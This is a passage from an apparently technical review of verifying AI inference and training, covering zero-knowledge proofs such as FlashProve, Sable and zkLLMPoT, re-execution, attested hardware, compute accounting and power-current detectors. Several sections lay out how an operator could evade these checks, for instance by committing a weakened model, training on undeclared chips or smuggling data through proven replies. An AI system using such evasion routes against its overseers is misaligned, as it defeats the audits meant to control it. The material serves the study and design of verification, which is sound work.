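| Sampled openings | a false computation differing from the true one almost everywhere | milliseconds of proving |
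| Private inference | encryption and a trusted list of test results | encrypted inference |
| FlashProve | hash functions and a correct verifier | 70 to 95 times the GPU time |

*Attested hardware* is a chip that runs the model in an encrypted environment and signs a statement about the code and model it has loaded. The model runs once, with no proof to compute. The checker must trust the manufacturer to design the chip well and guard its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and usually don't suit the very largest models. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also points to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as the timing of memory access. Still, attested hardware is the only one of the lighter methods that readily works with secret weights and an outside checker, so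 it is FlashProve's closest competitor.

*Re-execution* means someone else runs the model on the same text and compares the results. In VeriLLM, a system for networks of independent computers, the checker runs the model over the prompt and reply in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the reply again. Randomly chosen checkers vote, and a disputed vote goes to a second group, so the system is secure if most checkers in the whole network are honest. To stop checkers from approving replies without running the model, each must submit randomly selected intermediate values from its own run.

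Wang and colleagues estimate the overhead at about 1 per cent of the original inference, but their formula gives that figure only if the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. In Solberg's SGLang test, where the prompt was eight times as long as the reply, one pass over the text would take more than a third as long as the original inference, which is still far less time than a cryptographic proof would take.

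Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, requires only the reply itself. It compares the generated tokens with the predictions of a trusted reference program to separate ordinary numerical noise from real faults. *TOPLOC*'s fingerprints take up about 8 kilobytes for 1,024 tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the size of a FlashProve proof. In tests, they detected every changed model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. Both methods require the checker to have a copy of the model, so a company with secret weights would have to give the checker access to them or do the checking itself.

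When a model's weights are open, re-execution is usually the better way to check its replies. Anyone who has Sable's integer model and a suitable GPU can repeat a 4,096-token computation in about 2 seconds and compare the tokens exactly. Making and checking the proof takes nearly two minutes. The proof is mainly useful to someone who has no such GPU, or who needs evidence that a third party can check later without one.

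*Sampled openings* avoid rerunning the whole model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every intermediate value of the computation in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider opens only the values along them. If the provider ran a different model, nearly all its intermediate values differ from the true ones, so a few paths are likely to expose it.

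The method takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but its guarantee depends on a statistical property of neural networks. Tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B confirmed the property, and all the attacks tried, such as swapping the output scores, failed, though a cleverer attack might succeed. Like a random audit, the method works best with repeated queries and penalties.

The same work describes a variant with two competing servers. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until a single step is left, then recomputes only that step. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. The method requires at least one of the servers to be honest.

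*Private inference* lets a provider run a model on an encrypted prompt that it cannot read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to hide a test inside the prompt. The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions and uses the attention mask to isolate them from the real text. The provider returns the model's scores for every position, and the user compares the scores for the extra tokens with a precomputed list. In the paper's tests, honest runs differed from the list by at most 10.9 on its distance measure. After a single step of further training on one text, the difference was at least 471.

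In a prompt of 100 tokens, a provider has about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing where the three test tokens are. But it can omit one token at random and still pass 97 per cent of the time, or omit half the tokens and pass 12 per cent. The method also assumes public weights. Pal and colleagues report that, on Llama-2-7B, one of their protocols was 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge proof then available. Sable is faster than zkLLM by a larger factor, so the protocol has probably lost its speed advantage, although Sable ran on newer hardware and doesn't hide the prompt.

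### Which objections the November results answered

Before November 2026, most specialists in lighter verification methods dismissed cryptographic proofs for large models. In 2025 Wang and colleagues called them impractical for transformers, citing hours-long proving times, setup ceremonies and circuits too rigid for new designs. In February 2026 Pal and colleagues wrote that proofs were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models.

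At the AViD meeting in May 2026, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how his group and others had been closing the speed gap over the previous two years. According to the meeting's summary, real-time proofs for frontier models in the coming years were increasingly plausible.

The objection about size does not apply to FlashProve, and the objection about overheads in the thousands applies to neither new system, since both have overheads below 100. Their hash-based commitments also need no setup ceremony. The complaint about rigid circuits still partly applies. Sable's prover handles three models from two generations, including a mixture of experts, but Solberg had to add new checks for the newer designs, and every further architecture may need more.

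Neither system resolves the conflict between exact proofs and floating-point servers, and neither can handle a context window close to 256,000 tokens. noze had already criticized Attestable over length in August 2026. On 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying an international agreement on AI were still not ready to deploy. That judgment is fair for proofs of inference, given a prototype limited to 1,024 tokens. Anthropic says only that such proofs could contribute to a toolkit for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

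FlashProve takes 58 seconds to prove a single request, so Chen's real-time proofs have not arrived either. An auditor who samples yesterday's replies can wait that long, but the delay may be too long for a bank that wants proof of which model approved a payment before it sends the money. The bank would also need a proof of every such reply, at the full overhead.

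## Proofs of training and of what else the chips computed

Inference proofs can catch providers that swap models. According to Anthropic, they also "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses *pacing* for any step that delays the arrival of AI with a given level of capability. A regulator enforcing a pacing rule may want evidence for three separate statements.

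| Statement | Evidence needed | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| This model gave this reply | an inference proof | FlashProve and Sable, for short and medium texts |
| The developer trained this model as declared | proofs of training steps, or of a random sample | small networks and single fine-tuning steps |
| These chips ran nothing else | an account of every chip and all its time | proposals and early experiments |

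The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds other claims a verifier may want to check, such as which safety tests a developer ran and what the results were.

### Why training is harder to prove

Training repeats one step up to millions of times. In each step, the developer runs the model on a batch of text and computes the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicted each next token. A backward pass then computes the *gradient*, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and an *optimizer* uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

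For a layer that computes $Y=XW$, let $G$ be the gradient for $Y$. The backward pass computes

$$\nabla_W=X^{\top}G,\qquad \nabla_X=GW^{\top}.$$

Each of these products takes as much arithmetic as the original, so a training step takes about three times as much as a forward pass. With exact integers, sumcheck could prove all three products the same way.

The optimizer is less convenient to prove. Adam, the usual choice, stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. A model with 405 billion weights therefore needs 405 billion square roots and as many divisions per step. The weights also change at every step, so the prover can't reuse one commitment for millions of proofs as FlashProve does. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to a model of about this size, and doing that a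 million times would take one machine 74 years.

Rounding is a further problem. Developers mix 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers in training because 16-bit weights would lose small updates. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, 1 + 0.001 rounds to 1. Sable converts a finished model to integers once, whereas an integer version of training would have to control rounding errors through millions of updates, each building on the last. Training also splits sums across thousands of chips, so the floating-point non-determinism that Sable avoids in inference affects training too.

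*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) takes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as its example of a frontier training run and assumes a budget of $100 million. The run used about $3.8\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations on 16,384 H100s. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is 15.6 trillion tokens. If proving took 50 times as much computation as training, roughly Sable's overhead for inference, proving the whole run would cost $5 billion and need 819,200 H100s to keep pace with the training. At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, training would take about 67 days, and proving it on the original 16,384 chips would take nine years.

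Even a 50-fold overhead is optimistic, because nobody has measured one that low for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 500,000-fold, which would put the cost at $50 trillion. Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves complete training steps, took 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving a million steps would take 28 years, and Llama 3.1 405B is 40,000 times larger than that classifier. VeriLoRA proves a step on a 13-billion-parameter language model in about 250 seconds, but only for a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

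### zkLLMPoT tests the finished model

zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, avoids these difficulties by not proving the training at all. As Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor first chooses a measure, normally the loss, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer commits to the finished weights. Only then does the auditor choose the test text, and the trainer proves what loss the committed model has on it.

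The loss is the sum of $-\ln p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the loss is 0.69 + 2.08 = 2.77. The average is 1.39, so the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4.

The proof covers one forward pass and the loss calculation, but not the backward pass or the optimizer. It is a spot check of the finished model, so a company that had copied someone else's weights could pass it. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as evidence of a model's provenance or general safety.

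The check is still useful for claims about what a model can do. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on biomedical text reduced the average loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could test such a claim without seeing the weights. With small changes to the last step of the proof, an auditor could also compare a model's loss on two groups of texts to test fairness, or check for an unusually low loss on a private document, which would suggest that the model memorised it.

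However, a single short text gives a noisy result. If the losses of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 511 predictions has a standard error of about 0.09, even if the text is typical. That is small enough to detect a drop of 0.33, but detecting smaller differences requires more texts. The texts also have to be new, because the trainer may have trained on anything already on the internet.

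For a 512-token text on one A100, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. For the four smaller models, the proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, and the one-off commitment takes 138 to 206 seconds.

Softmax takes 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for these four models, while the matrix products with the weights take only 4 to 6 seconds. Each layer of OPT-1.3B has 32 attention heads and therefore 32 × 512 × 512, or 8.4 million, attention scores. As in zkLLM, each score needs several lookups. Attention's large share of the work also helps explain why proving time grows only 8.3-fold when the parameter count grows 104-fold.

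These times are sums of separate measurements on made-up data of the right dimensions, with some costs interpolated, rather than timings of complete proofs. The code is not yet public. The 13-billion-parameter result works out to about 20 picoseconds per parameter per token, while zkLLM, whose GPU code zkLLMPoT reuses, takes 27 to 30 on texts four times as long. The speed advantage over Kaizen therefore comes from proving an easier statement, not from a breakthrough in proving training.

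Loss has also recently become important to regulation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the discussion but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems.

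zkLLMPoT would not be enough to enforce such a limit. Its commitment stops a trainer from making a model look better than it is, but a company under a limit has the opposite incentive. It could commit to a weaker model, or a deliberately damaged copy, and keep the strong one secret. The auditor would also need evidence that no stronger model exists, which requires knowing what the company's chips have been doing.

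### Checking random steps of a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking the training itself only at random points. Before training starts, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, the GPUs hash six tables of numbers per layer at every step. A separate device, which the auditor installs on the network cables, records hashes of the traffic between machines. Without that independent record, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

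The auditor then picks a step, a table and some random entries. The developer reloads the weights from that step, reruns the step on ordinary GPUs and supplies the numbers. A zkVM checks that they match the published hashes and recomputes the chosen entries. It has built-in circuits for BF16 and 32-bit arithmetic, so it reproduces the GPU's own rounding instead of requiring an integer model.

Floating-point rounding breaks the identity behind the sumcheck for matrix products, so the proposal uses a weaker check, which samples 4,605 entries of each product. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$. But if only one of the 16.8 million entries in a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is wrong, the sample would include it about once in 3,600 attempts, whereas sumcheck on exact integers would almost certainly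 catch it.

Sampling also takes more work per product than sumcheck. Each multiply-add needs about 90 constraints in the zkVM, so the 4,605 entries need 1.7 billion. The sumcheck for an integer product of that size takes about 50 million multiplications. The proposal is practical only because the auditor checks so few steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a recent version of sumcheck for approximate arithmetic could replace the sampling, but nobody has yet made it work for this purpose.

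They estimate that the developer's own costs would rise by 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 million to $10 million for the Llama run. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Large runs also often split single matrix products among GPUs, and with current software a fixed order would reduce the communication speed between them by 64 to 89 per cent.

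The proofs could also enforce a limit on computation. Each one would add the operations in its step to a running total and show that the total is still below a preset maximum. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and the Llama run used nearly four times that number. The total would cover only the declared run, so it would not reveal a second run on other chips.

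Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems. They think the riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. They overlook Kaizen, though Kaizen does not reproduce a GPU's floating-point arithmetic. The design leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres, so it would not yet cover much of how companies build frontier models.

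### Accounting for all the chips

An inference proof shows that a certain model produces a certain reply, but not which chip did the work or what the other chips were doing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs and needs 6,000 of them to serve its customers. The operator could generate a proof of every reply on machines elsewhere and still train a forbidden model on the other 4,000.

A full account of what the chips computed starts from the number of chips. In this example, they provide 240,000 GPU-hours a day. Generating the replies uses 144,000 of those, and the operator has to account for the other 96,000. Lifland divides the task into checking that the visible chips did what the company declared and ruling out hidden chips.

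In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload with its GPU-hours, user and chip type, publish the totals, and let an outside auditor check them. In their example, research to make AI more capable takes 64 per cent of the computing, serving customers takes 21 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle. Inference proofs could help confirm the share for customers, but would not account for the much larger share for research.

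Even for replies to customers, a proof confirms the tokens but not the GPU-hours spent producing them. SGLang, for example, served Qwen2.5-32B 1.7 times as fast as Solberg's program. A company that declared the slower program and secretly ran the faster one could free about 42 per cent of the GPU time for something else. The auditor therefore has to know how fast the company could have produced the replies, whatever software it declares.

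Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error in such accounts to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to cheat. For a company with a million H100s, that would still be 60,000 chips, more than three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Rounding errors can reveal some hidden work. An operator could add extra requests to a batch without reporting them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that an extra request often changes the last digits of the numbers computed for the others. An auditor who recomputes a reply with the declared number of requests can see a mismatch. The test misses some extra requests because some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, and all batch sizes do when the server reads texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. It also doesn't work with Sable's exact integers.

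Physical measurements don't depend on the replies. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) externally measured the electric current to a GPU and trained a detector only on permitted activity, which was inference and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows with forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

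The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would set off more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. It can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor records the examples of permitted work.

### Inference proofs during a training pause

Inference proofs would be most useful under a rule that allowed no training. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) describes how to check that monitored chips run only permitted models, using zero-knowledge proofs or repeated computation alongside measures against undeclared work. Lui cautions against relying on this approach alone because checking training, though harder, would let some training continue.

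If monitored servers could send only proven replies, hidden training across many of them would be very slow. The gradients of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A server that sends 1,000 tokens of text per second, at about 4 bytes per token, would need more than six years to send them, even if every byte secretly carried gradient data. Compression would shorten this, and a server training a model small enough to fit on it alone would not need to send anything until training finished.

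FlashProve's test is looser than Sable's, and an operator could exploit that freedom to smuggle out data. Sable fixes every token, though the timing of the replies could still carry a signal.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers cruder measures that governments might introduce quickly, such as unplugging cables between racks, limiting bandwidth and periodically erasing the machines' memory. Its author knew of no prototype good enough to show that inference checks would substantially slow training.

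A determined state is harder to monitor than a company. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the United States and China need not wait for better technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. These auditors could inspect the other 4,000 GPUs in the example and read the code running on them, but they would also see the trade secrets that zero-knowledge proofs protect, and they would still have to find any chips the companies had not declared.
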